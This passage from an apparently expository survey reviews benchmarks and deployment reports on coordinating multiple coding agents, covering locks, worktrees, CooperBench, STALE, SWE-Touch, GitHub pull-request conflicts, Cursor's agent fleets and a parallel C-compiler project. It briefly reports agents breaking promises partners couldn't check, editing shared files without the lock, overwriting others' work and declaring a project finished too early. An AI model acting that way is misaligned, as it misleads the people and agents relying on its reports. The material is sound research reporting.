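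Ignoring claims may often be useful. In 65 runs with readable logs, agents left an average of 11% of the changed files unclaimed. Runs with at least one unclaimed file averaged a grade of 0.67, compared with 0.58 for runs with none. This is only a correlation, and the busiest or most capable teams may have bothered less with claims. Still, it is a reason not to make every claim a strict lock, which would have kept the fourth agent from writing the missing file.

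Claims in plain messages are less dependable than claims that a system checks. On a larger task, Cho and Lee ran two trials in which agents could only announce their claims in chat. In one, both agents announced at the same moment, neither noticed the conflict, and the finished program passed no tests. All seven runs with a claim tool succeeded. Two trials are far too few to estimate how often chat claims fail, but messages crossing in the same way could explain why one round of talk didn't help the philosophers.

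### Locks without a record of finished work

A lock shows that someone is working on a task now, but not that someone finished it an hour ago. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) measured how much this matters with up to 32 simulated agents that drew overlapping tasks from a common pool. Some had no coordination, some had only locks, and some had locks and a shared log of completed tasks.

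| 32 agents with | Completed work that repeats a finished task | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Locks | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Locks and a shared log | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Locks stopped agents from doing the same task simultaneously. But as soon as one agent released its lock, another could take the lock and repeat the task. In a second run with heavier competition, Sarkar counted 180 repeated tasks with locks alone and 36 with no coordination.

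The agents were short scripts, not language models, so the results reflect the rules they were given more than how a real team would behave. The 0% follows almost directly from programming the agents to skip tasks logged as complete. A language model might forget to check the log, or might notice on its own that the work was already there. Sarkar also developed the logging system used in the test. The point about locks doesn't depend on any of this, and it applies to any team whose only signal is "someone is working on this".

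### Separate copies and a proper merge

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested whether agents should share a directory. A manager agent identifies the dependencies between parts of a project and assigns each part to an "engineer" agent once the parts it depends on are finished. Each engineer works in its own Git worktree, runs the relevant tests and submits a commit. If merging the commit produces a conflict, the engineer that submitted it has to fetch the latest version and resolve the conflict.

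For comparison, all the engineers worked in one directory, and the manager assigned them separate files and warned them not to interfere with each other. Both arrangements used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents write Python libraries to pass existing tests. In PaperBench, they write code to reproduce a research paper.

| Benchmark | One agent | Shared directory with instructions | Separate worktrees |
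| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |

Instructions alone helped where the files and their dependencies were clear from the start. On PaperBench, where the manager had to invent the structure, a team sharing a directory did slightly worse than one agent. Worktrees gave the best result on both benchmarks. But their lead on Commit0-Lite is small given how much results depend on the manager's choices. In two runs of the worktree system on one library, the pass rate was 34.3% when the manager assigned a file that much of the code depended on, and 8.7% when it left that file unassigned.

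These results differ from Cho and Lee's, in which separate folders did very badly, because of what happened after the separate work was done. Cho and Lee's agents never had to reconcile their work, because the later file replaced the earlier one. Geng and Neubig's engineers had to resolve textual conflicts and test their code before submitting it. Isolation seems to help when the merge exposes conflicts and someone has the job of fixing them. When neither condition holds, isolation can hide conflicts altogether.

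Working in parallel didn't save time. On Commit0-Lite, a team of four engineer agents took 1,583 seconds and cost about four times as much as a single agent, which took 693 seconds. The engineers wrote code at the same time, but the manager merged their work one commit at a time. Results improved when the team grew from two engineers to four, then got worse with eight. The extra computing doesn't seem to explain the better scores, since raising a single agent's limit from 100 to 200 steps brought little improvement and sometimes lowered its score.

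## Experiments: coding agents with missing or outdated information

Geng and Neubig's engineer agents had a manager that worked out how the parts of a project depended on each other. Three benchmarks from 2026 test agents without that help. In CooperBench, two agents can exchange messages but can't see each other's code. In STALE, one agent, usually without knowing it, relies on code that someone else is changing. In SWE-Touch, someone edits the code that an agent is already working on.

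### Two features in separate copies

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features to add to the same version of a program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote joint solutions to confirm that the two features in each task are compatible, but in 77.3% of the tasks, the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict.

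A test works as follows:

1. Each agent gets the description of one feature and its own copy of the code. It can't see the other agent's description or copy.
2. The agents work at the same time and can take up to 100 actions each. They can send messages, which appear in the recipient's prompt at its next step.
3. The benchmark merges the two sets of changes. If an ordinary Git merge doesn't give working code, it tries keeping both sides' lines, and then uses a small language model to settle trivial conflicts.
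4. The benchmark runs both features' tests on the merged code. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

For comparison, Khatua and colleagues also gave both features to a single agent.

| Model | Tasks completed by one agent | Tasks completed by two agents | Two agents as a share of one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 315 (48%) | 183 (28%) | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) | 55% |
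| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) | 73% |

With every model, two agents did worse than one. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Weak coding doesn't explain the whole gap. In an October 2026 revision of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone. Under the same constraints, agents solved 3 in 10 tasks and pairs of human developers solved 9 in 10, so the tasks are manageable even when the work is split.

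In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The exact rates probably don't generalize, because the tasks came from only three groups of related features, and pairs did much better on them than on the whole benchmark. Some of the fall may have happened simply because more features had to pass. If each extra agent adds a feature that has to pass its tests, and features succeed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two features implies 83% for each, which predicts 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

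### Agreeing on where to edit but not on what to build

Messages reduced textual conflicts for most models but didn't make pairs more successful. The following table gives the percentage of tasks completed, first if the benchmark had stopped after an ordinary Git merge and then after all its merge steps. (The source calls these rates "merge success", but they appear to count only merges that passed the tests, because the final ones match the pairs' overall success rates.)

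| Model and merge method | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, ordinary Git merge | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5, all merge steps | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary Git merge | 12.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, all merge steps | 27.3% | 25.9% |

With an ordinary merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate by nearly half. The advantage disappeared once the benchmark also tried keeping both sides' lines, probably because this repaired many of the conflicts that messages would have prevented. So the finding that messages don't help depends partly on this extra step. Teams whose merge tool stops at every conflict might well benefit from messages, at least with these two models. Across all five models, the average gain under an ordinary merge was only two percentage points.

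Khatua and colleagues' explanation is instead that agents agreed on where to edit but not on what to build. Pairs of agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. These are only correlations, but pairs that planned early had fewer conflicts at seven of eight difficulty levels.

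In one failed task, two agents each had to add an option to `groupby`, a function in the Jinja template library that sorts items into groups. Agent 1's option, `case_sensitive`, controls whether "CA" and "ca" belong to different groups and should be off by default. Agent 2's option reverses the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same list of parameters, so the agents had to coordinate.

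The two agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and who would edit what. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 added both options to its own copy. It then announced that `case_sensitive` was on by default, and neither agent noticed the mistake. Khatua and colleagues point out that a single message stating the correct default would have prevented the failure.

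At one point, agent 2 said it would wait for agent 1 to finish editing the file. Waiting was no use because the agents had separate copies, so agent 2 would not receive the edit unless agent 1 sent the text of its change.

The prompt may have encouraged agents to concentrate on location. It told them they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and asked them to divide files by line number. It also asked them to share their approach early, but it didn't mention agreeing on names, default values or behavior.

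In another task, agent A saw that its work would conflict with agent B's and asked, "Which approach would you prefer?" B never replied. A proceeded as though it hadn't asked, and the two agents continued with different assumptions. The system puts each message in the recipient's next prompt, so the message wasn't lost, although B may already have finished.

A question that includes a default would be safer. For example, A could have written, "I'll keep your function and rename mine unless you object." B could then accept the plan by saying nothing. This still fails if B never reads the message or ignores it. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other had acted as if it weren't happening. In 32%, an agent broke a promise that its partner couldn't check without seeing the code. The other 26% were failures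 to exchange information, like the unanswered question.

### Newer models and shared code

Results for GPT-5.5, a newer model, suggest that agents seeing each other's code matters more than using a better model. In May 2026, the benchmark's website reported on a 50-task sample, and it also gives results on the full benchmark for three of the same arrangements (CooperBench, 2026).

| Arrangement with GPT-5.5 | 50-task sample | Full benchmark |
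| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents without shared code | 13 of 48 (27%) | not reported |
| Two agents with a shared Git repository | 28 of 50 (56%) | 329 of 645 (51%) |
| One agent | 24 of 47 (51%) | 362 of 652 (56%) |
| A lead agent and a member, with a shared task list | 31 of 50 (62%) | 390 of 636 (61%) |

Without shared code, pairs completed only about half as many tasks as a single agent, much as they had with GPT-5. A shared repository removed most of the gap. The differences among the last three arrangements are too small to be reliable with only 50 tasks, but results from the larger, full benchmark suggest that a lead agent helps.

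The lead agent helps mainly because it is responsible for combining the two features. In 32% of the pairs with a shared repository and no lead, both agents submitted identical code. They had fetched each other's changes and lost one of the features. This never happened with a lead agent. But the lead had to keep working for about two minutes after the member finished, and if it combined the features badly, no other agent was there to fix the result.

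Failures were often easy to detect. In 72% of the failed pairs without a lead agent, and 87% of those with one, the submitted code was too broken for the tests to start. Trying to run the combined code before submitting it would have revealed these failures, though not necessarily how to fix them.

CooperBench also tested GPT-5.5 with different agent software and found 22 failed tasks in which the two agents' changes had merged cleanly. In some, each agent had written its own version of the same helper function. These semantic conflicts appeared only when the tests ran.

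*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose working rules after repeated problems, and the software enforces each rule once the group approves it. One rule requires a review and up-to-date tests before anyone merges a change to a shared interface. On 47 CooperBench tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary pairs completed 13, a single agent 26, and pairs using Relic 28. The Relic pairs' small lead over a single agent could easily be chance, but their lead over ordinary pairs is large.

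In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues took rules that one group of agents had learned and gave them to new agents on other projects. The new agents passed 25.4% of test cases without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them. The true gain from enforcement could be from 1 to 16 percentage points.

Du and colleagues also judged 183 of CooperBench's 652 tasks to be broken. On the other 469, Relic completed 79.1%, and the best published result for pairs without a lead was 59.1%. If that many tasks are broken, the benchmark understates how often agents succeed. Comparisons between one agent and two on the same tasks should be less affected.

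### Patches that pass alone and fail together

A pair of agents in CooperBench can fail because of a textual conflict, a semantic conflict or an ordinary bug in one agent's code. In September, *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) introduced STALE, a benchmark designed to isolate semantic conflicts.

Their main example is a program that looks up prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache, which keeps a copy of each price after the first lookup. A also changes the existing update function so that it removes outdated prices from the cache. Meanwhile, agent B starts from the original code and adds a function that updates many prices at once, writing directly to the database. The two patches (sets of changes) merge cleanly, but the program then does this:

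| Step | Price in the database | Price in the cache | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up a price | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Change it to 80 with B's function | 80 | 100 | |
| Look it up again | 80 | 100 | 100, which is wrong |

Each patch works on its own. A's patch introduced a rule that every update must clear the cached price, and B had no way to know about it.

To measure such failures, Xia and colleagues run one set of tests on the code with A's patch, with B's patch and with both. Let F_A, F_B and F_AB be the sets of tests that fail in each case. The interference is

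Δ = |F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)|,

which is the number of tests that fail with both patches but pass with either one alone. They reuse exactly the same patches in all three cases, so differences between runs of an agent can't affect the result.

They applied this to real pull requests from Django, a framework for building websites in Python. From 685 merged pull requests, they found 417 pairs that changed at least one file in common, could start from the same version of the code, and merged without textual conflicts. Agents then did each task from scratch without seeing the other. Interference occurred in only 1 of 834 runs.

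The first count of interference had been much higher because of a grading mistake. The researchers ran only its own task's tests on each patch alone, but ran both tasks' tests on the merged code. If B's patch alone broke one of A's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. Nearly all the apparent interference disappeared when they ran the same tests in every case and discarded the agents' edits to test files.

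Xia and colleagues also constructed tasks in which interference was likely. For each of 12 helper functions in Django, they wrote a script that would break existing calls by renaming the function, adding a required argument or changing the type of the result. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 had to write new code that used the original function. In one task, it wrote a phone-number cleanup function that called `phone2numeric`, while the script renamed that helper to `phone_to_numeric`. Interference occurred in 105 of 108 runs (97%).

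The two results differ so much mainly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. In the constructed tasks, the agent has to use the function that the script breaks, so failure is almost guaranteed. In the reviewed pairs, two changes to the same file may be unrelated. Even when they are related, one may only add to an interface, so old calls still work. A weaker model doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.5 also had no interference in 72 runs on the most closely related reviewed pairs.

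Xia and colleagues suggest that development and review had already made the real pull requests compatible. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the agents wrote new patches that nobody had reviewed. Review could only have affected which tasks were in the project's history, how they were described and what their tests checked.

The measure may also miss some interference. A test of B's new function fails when only A's patch is present, because the function doesn't exist yet, so the formula, taken literally, excludes that test even if the merge breaks the function. It would exclude a test of the cache example for the same reason. For the constructed tasks, the researchers evidently used a looser count, which included any run where the agent's code passed its tests alone and failed them after the merge. If they applied the strict formula to the reviewed pairs, 1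 in 834 is probably too low.

Neither figure estimates how often agents interfere with each other in everyday work, as Xia and colleagues say of the constructed tasks. (The next section covers conflict rates in real repositories.)

The constructed tasks are more useful for testing a remedy. When GPT-5.5 received a short message describing the finished change, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded, including all 36 with a changed result type. Most of the remaining failures seem to have been textual conflicts, because the agent sometimes edited the helper function itself when the change added a required argument. Among runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded.

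The message was accurate, complete and about a finished change, so 82% is probably optimistic for agents working at the same time. Someone also has to work out which agents need the message. Lyu and colleagues' notice system does this using its record of what each agent has read.

### Code that changes under a working agent

Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, tested agents that shared a working directory with someone else. Their framework, SWE-Touch, mainly uses tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair real software bugs.

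1. For each task, a separate agent writes a small edit that looks reasonable but conflicts with the correct repair. The edits average seven changed lines.
2. The framework checks that the edit doesn't fix the bug, and that the code still fails its tests or the reference repair no longer applies when someone tries to add it.
3. When the tested agent reads or changes the relevant code, the framework applies the edit and sends a message from a simulated user who claims to have made it.
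4. The framework can repeat this twice if the agent returns to the same code. The user becomes more insistent each time, and finally tells the agent to stop undoing the edit.

Nine models each attempted 200 tasks three times with the edits and three times without them.

| Model | Bugs fixed without edits | Bugs fixed with edits | Loss in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | 1.3 |
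| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | 1.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | 11.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | 16.5 |

The losses, which Tan and colleagues calculated before rounding, averaged 7.7 points. How well a model fixes bugs alone doesn't reliably predict its loss. For example, MiniMax M2.7 ranked third without edits and eighth with them.

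Interruptions alone don't seem to cause the drop in scores. Seven of the models lost an average of 0.1 points when the edits were small steps towards the correct repair, but 7.2 points with the conflicting edits.

Tan and colleagues then examined 526 runs in which the model failed a task with the edits that it had solved without them. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced it with other incorrect code, and in 11.6% it corrected only part of the problem. The pattern varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.8 keeping the conflicting code in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replacing it with a faulty repair.

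An agent that kept an edit may still have noticed the conflict. The simulated user announced the edits and insisted they were correct, and agents often have good reason to follow a user's wishes. Asking the user wouldn't have helped much, because it had been instructed to defend the edit. SWE-Touch therefore tests whether agents can notice a change and reconcile it with their task, not what happens when another agent silently changes the code. The edits were also wrong by design, whereas another agent's edit would usually be a sensible part of some other task.

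In a small additional test without the messages, four models lost between 1.0 and 9.5 points in a single run. Three of them did slightly worse when the edits came with messages, although the differences could be chance. This is consistent with the benefit of messages in STALE, because those messages accurately described a change that the agent had to adapt to, while the SWE-Touch messages described code as sound when the agent needed to reject it.

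The models that challenged the edits most often tended to lose the least. But in a sample of 64 runs in which the agent opposed the final edit, 18 still failed. The successful and failed runs both had a median of one test command after that edit, so what agents test probably matters more than how often they test.

### Re-reading before writing and testing after merging

Re-reading helps only if the agent can see the other agent's change. In CooperBench's original setup, agents couldn't see each other's changes, so re-reading the files would have shown each agent only its own work. The shared repository made re-reading possible, and GPT-5.5 pairs then did about as well as a single agent. STALE's message substitutes for re-reading by giving the agent the part of the other's finished work that affects its own.

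Re-reading can't reveal unsaved work, so the agent that merges second has to do the checking, because only that agent can see both changes. In the cache example, if A merges first, B can find the new cache and make its bulk update clear that cache. If B merges first, A has to look for every function that writes prices, including any added since A started.

SWE-Touch gives agents the opposite problem. The edit appears in code that they are already examining, so they have a good chance of seeing it, but many accept it. An agent that re-reads a file therefore also needs to compare the new contents with its task. (Some coding agents have instructions to stop and ask when they find unexpected changes, which a later section discusses.)

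Testing the merged code can catch errors that re-reading misses, but only if the tests cover them.

| Failure | Would re-reading have helped? | Would testing the merged code have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent calls a function that another has renamed | Yes, once the new name is visible | Yes, if a test runs the call |
| Two agents use different default values | Yes, if they can see each other's code | Only if a test checks the default |
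| Both agents fetch each other's work and lose a feature | Only if they compare it with both tasks | Yes, if they run both features' tests |
| A user inserts a mistaken edit | Only if the agent checks it against the task | Yes, if a test covers the affected behavior |

CooperBench and STALE both use tests that the agents can't see. In a real project, agents have only the existing tests and the ones they write. Each agent should submit tests for its feature along with the code, so that whoever merges the work can run both sets. Both sets may still miss a failure that occurs only when the features are combined. In the cache example, A's tests might use only the old update function, while B's tests might never look up a price before changing it. The agent that merges second would have to write a test that looks up a price, updates it in bulk and looks it up again.

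Testing also catches problems late. A failed test after the merge may show that two patches are incompatible only after both agents have finished, and whoever repairs the code has to understand both patches. Re-reading takes much less work if it catches the problem before an agent builds on an outdated function. It makes sense for the agent that merges second to re-read whatever its work depends on and then test the combined code. As with optimistic concurrency control, no one else should merge between the test and the final save.

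## Deployed coding agents: pull-request records and large fleets

Experiments can show how agents fail when researchers set up a conflict, but not how often agents collide in ordinary work. Public GitHub records provide some of that evidence. For larger groups of agents, most of the evidence comes from companies' accounts of running many agents on one project.

### Conflicts with the main branch

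Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, started from AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. They kept the 142,652 unmerged requests, both open and closed. They simulated merging each one into its target branch, using the branch's current state for open requests and its state at the time of closing for closed ones. The simulation worked for 107,026 requests (75.03%). For the rest, the necessary commits or the whole repository had usually become unavailable. Of the simulated merges, 29,609 (27.67%) had textual conflicts. The median conflict involved two files, but some were much larger, and the average was 540 conflicting lines.

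This rate covers only agents' unmerged requests. A merged request has no textual conflict left at the time of merging. If nearly all the excluded requests had been merged, and requests whose simulations failed had conflicts at the same rate, then about 4% of the whole collection had an unresolved conflict. More must have had one at some point, since people and agents resolve conflicts before merging, but Git keeps no record of the earlier state.

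Conflicts probably didn't cause most of the rejections. Ogenrwot and Businge cite earlier research in which conflicts accounted for just over 1% of rejections. A pull request that nobody wants also stays open while the main branch keeps changing, so neglect may have caused the conflict.

The conflict rate rose with the size of the change, from 9.9% for pull requests with a median of 2 changed lines to nearly 30% at 25 lines and 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines, then fell slightly for larger requests. Splitting a large change into smaller requests could still make a conflict more likely. If four 25-line requests each had an independent 30% chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict would be 76%, compared with about 33% for a single 100-line request. Splitting might still help if reviewers merge small requests sooner.

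| Agent | Requests simulated | With conflicts (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot | 16,954 | 15.24% (14.69–15.78) |
| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.75% (18.83–20.67) |
| Devin | 8,241 | 22.85% (21.94–23.76) |
| Claude Code | 779 | 25.93% (22.85–29.01) |
| OpenAI Codex | 73,856 | 31.85% (31.51–32.18) |

Codex produced 69% of the sample, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex's rate. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the changes, the type of project or how long pull requests stayed open, so it is weak evidence of which agent is most careful. It also lacks a matching figure for pull requests written by people.

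### Pull requests that overlap in time

A conflict with the main branch can come from anyone's earlier change, including a person's. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* instead looks at pairs of agent-written pull requests. It covers 33,596 requests in 2,807 repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these requests, 26,691 (79.4%) were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same repository, and 40.2% of repositories had at least one such overlap. Counting each request as open for an extra day before and after raises the share of overlapping requests to 93.3%.

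Pull requests can overlap even when the work doesn't, because an agent may finish its code and then wait weeks for a review. Ten repositories account for 91.4% of the 580,913 overlapping pairs. In 99.5% of the pairs, both requests came from the same product, such as two runs of Codex. Most pairs therefore involve near-identical agents, for which ties are hardest to break.

The researchers then merged a sample of pairs, taking at most one of each kind per repository. Textual conflicts occurred in 48 of 115 pairs from different agents (41.7%, 95% interval 33.1–50.9) and in 119 of 601 pairs from the same agent (19.8%, 95% interval 16.8–23.2).

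The same researchers later weakened this result in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*. Repositories that use several agents may be more prone to conflict for other reasons, so the researchers compared the two kinds of pair within the 60 repositories that had both. The gap shrank to 43.3% against 28.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.078). They no longer claim that mixing agents from different companies causes conflicts.

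In 57.6% of the reported conflicts, both agents had changed the same part of a file. In 26.8%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15.1%, each had created a file with the same name but different contents. Re-reading wouldn't have prevented this last kind of conflict before one of the files reached the main branch, so the agents would have needed something like a shared list of planned work.

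Out-of-date branches probably explain most of the 79 conflicts (47.3%) between requests that had changed entirely different files. The researchers could rebuild both changes from a common starting point in 48 of those 79 cases, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Updating both branches from the main branch should have the same effect, although the update can cause conflicts too. Checking whether two branches merge takes a median of 0.02 seconds, so a project can easily check every pair of open requests.

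### How much time yielding would take

The follow-up study also estimated how much longer projects would take if agents avoided overlaps by waiting. It simulated three rules for when each piece of work could start, using the history of 19,397 pull requests in 97 repositories. The figures are medians across repositories.

| Rule | Overlaps avoided | Increase in total time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time, in order of arrival | 100% | 167.3% |
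| Delay work that seems likely to touch the same files | 91.7% | 65.0% |
| The same, with perfect predictions | 100% | 33.4% |

Even with perfect foresight, waiting takes a lot of time, and much of it prevents harmless overlaps. An overlap here means only that two requests change the same file. When the researchers replayed 5,936 pairs that shared source files and that maintainers had later merged, 21.1% had textual conflicts. The simulation may overstate the loss, since its agents don't do other work while they wait.

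The researchers also traced how projects had settled 1,469 disputed passages from these conflicts. The final code matched the later pull request's version in 49.6% of them, the earlier one's in 28.4% and a simple combination of both in 12.8%, with some passages matching more than one. The remaining 23.8% matched none of these. An agent that always kept the newest version would therefore have chosen differently from the project about half the time.

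### Collisions that leave no record

These studies don't count semantic conflicts or work that agents never submitted. Sarkar points out that an abandoned duplicate never becomes a pull request, and that when two agents race to finish a task, only the winner's work appears in the record. Sarkar suggests that this hidden waste could partly explain why projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. That is possible, but Sarkar's data come from simulated agents, so they can't test it.

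Even submitted duplicates can be hard to spot. The follow-up study found 6,945 overlapping pairs with nearly the same title, and 79.6% of them had no changed file in common. Some pairs may be different tasks with similar names, or two versions that a user requested on purpose.

Finally, the records don't show what the agents knew. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* concludes from the conflict rate that agents had no awareness of one another, but an agent could have seen the other agent's pull request and gone ahead anyway. The difference matters for choosing a default, because an agent that didn't know about the other request needs a signal, and a better rule is needed for one that did. The data also end in July 2025, and developers have since moved to much stronger models.

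### Cursor's locks and cautious agents

In January 2026, Cursor, which makes the coding tool of the same name, reported that hundreds of agents had worked together for about a week to write a web browser with more than a million lines of code. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes the earlier designs that failed.

In the first design, all agents had equal status. They used a lock-protected shared file to see what others were doing, claim tasks and report progress. Agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it, or edited the file without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as two or three would have. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, the more detailed second post, puts the figure at one to three agents and adds that more prompting didn't help. Agents also had a tool for waiting until another agent finished, but they rarely used it.

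Locks also slowed agents down in the controlled comparisons, but here all twenty agents needed the same lock. Separate locks for separate tasks would probably have caused less waiting, and leases, which expire automatically, would have freed the locks that agents forgot to release.

Cursor then tried optimistic control, which was simpler and more robust, but the agents became cautious. They made small, safe changes, and none of them took on the hard parts of the browser. In effect, they yielded when choosing tasks. Counting conflicts wouldn't have revealed this, just as counting deadlocks didn't reveal that philosophers never ate.

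Giving agents different roles worked better. A planner wrote a plan, an executor handed out tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. But each round took as long as its slowest worker. Cursor then combined the planner and executor roles in one agent, which had too much to do. It sometimes stopped handing out tasks, did the work itself, or declared the project finished too early.

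In the final design of early 2026, a main planner divides the project and can give parts of it to subplanners, which can divide their parts further. Each worker gets one task and its own copy of the repository. Workers don't communicate with one another and have no information about the larger system. When a worker finishes, the planner that requested the task receives a report of what the worker did and any concerns. Coordination therefore happens mostly when planners divide the work.

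Cursor had also added an integrator, a single agent that checked and merged the changes from hundreds of workers. It quickly became a bottleneck, as a human supervisor could, so Cursor removed it and let workers resolve their own conflicts.

### Letting small errors through

Cursor at first required every commit to be completely correct, so a single typo could halt the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to fix the error, and many interfered with one another while trying to make the same repair.

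So Cursor began to tolerate small errors and some overlapping edits, expecting another agent to fix them soon. Lin reports that the error rate stayed low and steady but gives no figures. Lin suggests keeping a separate "green" branch for releases, where an agent regularly takes a snapshot of the code and repairs it.

The system's speed helps explain this choice. At its peak, it made about 1,000 commits an hour. If each commit had to pass a one-minute test before the next could go in, the limit would be 60 an hour. A fleet this large therefore has to test in batches, though two agents can test their combined code before every merge.

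Several conditions made the errors tolerable. Cursor never intended the browser for outside users, so a broken version harmed nobody. Each part of the project had a planner responsible for it. A compiler, which translates source code into a program that can run, catches many mistakes, including calls that use a renamed function's old name. Git keeps earlier versions, so agents can undo a bad commit. An agent that changes a live customer database has few of these advantages.

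### Seventy thousand conflicts

Cursor revised its "final" design within months. In July 2026, Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compared the old system with a new one by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The difference was greatest when all the agents ran Grok 4.5.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of run | Paused before two hours | Four hours |
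| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old system made about 68,000 commits in this run, roughly 70 times the new system's pace. Its conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor stopped it. Three of its packages were separate versions of the same SQL component because planners had unknowingly duplicated one another's work.

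In January, Lin wrote that workers could handle merge conflicts themselves. By July, Lin considered them bad at it and wrote that they "either overwrite the other change or abandon their own". A neutral third agent now resolves each conflict. This brings back a form of escalation, but only for conflicting changes, whereas the old integrator had to handle every change.

Cursor also tried to prevent conflicts. Planners must now make sure the same question isn't decided in two parts of the project, and they record decisions in shared documents. When a file gets too large and heavily used, the system blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up.

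Agents had also been too reluctant to touch central code, so an agent may now break such code on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. The compiler then reports an error wherever other code depends on the old version. The error serves as the missing coordination signal, and the agents responsible for that code find the comment and adapt. This would work well for the renamed function in the opening example, as long as a compiler checks the program.

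The comparison changed many things at once and seems to include only one run per system and set of models, so it can't show which change mattered most. The old system also did much better with some other models. After four hours, its test scores ranged from 11% to 77%, compared with 73% to 85% for the new one. Still, the Grok run suggests a limit to tolerating errors. Agents can clean up typos later, but if planners disagree about the design, each new commit can create more work than it resolves.

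### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's project used fewer agents and no planner. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile the Linux kernel, although it relied on an existing compiler for one step of booting Linux on ordinary PCs. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison) quotes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who likened the compiler to a competent textbook implementation.

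Each agent had its own copy of the repository and chose its own tasks:

1. The agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement.txt".
2. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronization forced the second to choose another.
3. After finishing, the agent fetched the others' changes, merged them with its own, submitted the result and deleted its claim.
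4. A new session then started with an empty context.

The agents had no other way to communicate. Merge conflicts were frequent. Carlini writes that Claude could resolve them, but doesn't say how many there were or how many repairs failed. Cursor had been equally confident in January. Sixteen agents produce far fewer conflicts than several hundred, so both accounts of what agents can handle may be right.

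The claims worked like locks without an expiry time. One agent accidentally killed its controlling program, which shut down its own loop. If it had been in the middle of a task, its claim would have stayed in the folder until someone removed it.

This system worked well while there were hundreds of failing tests, because each agent could choose a different one. It failed on the Linux kernel, which the agents had to compile as a whole. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Claiming tasks therefore helps only if an agent has something else to do when another agent has already claimed its task.

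Carlini solved this by giving the agents different tasks. GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the kernel's files, and Claude's compiler handled the rest, which were chosen at random. If the kernel then failed, the bug had to involve the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agent could narrow it down by giving some of them back to GCC. Different agents therefore found different bugs. As with the dining philosophers, random choices led identical agents to do different things, although here they determined which problem each agent faced rather than when it acted. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took an extra search.

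Late in the project, new features often broke existing ones. Carlini added stricter automatic tests to block such commits, the opposite of Cursor's decision. The difference in speed could explain both choices. Carlini's agents completed about six sessions an hour, which left plenty of time for testing, while Cursor's made up to 1,000 commits an hour. A compiler is also easy to test because established test suites exist.

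### Two writers and one index

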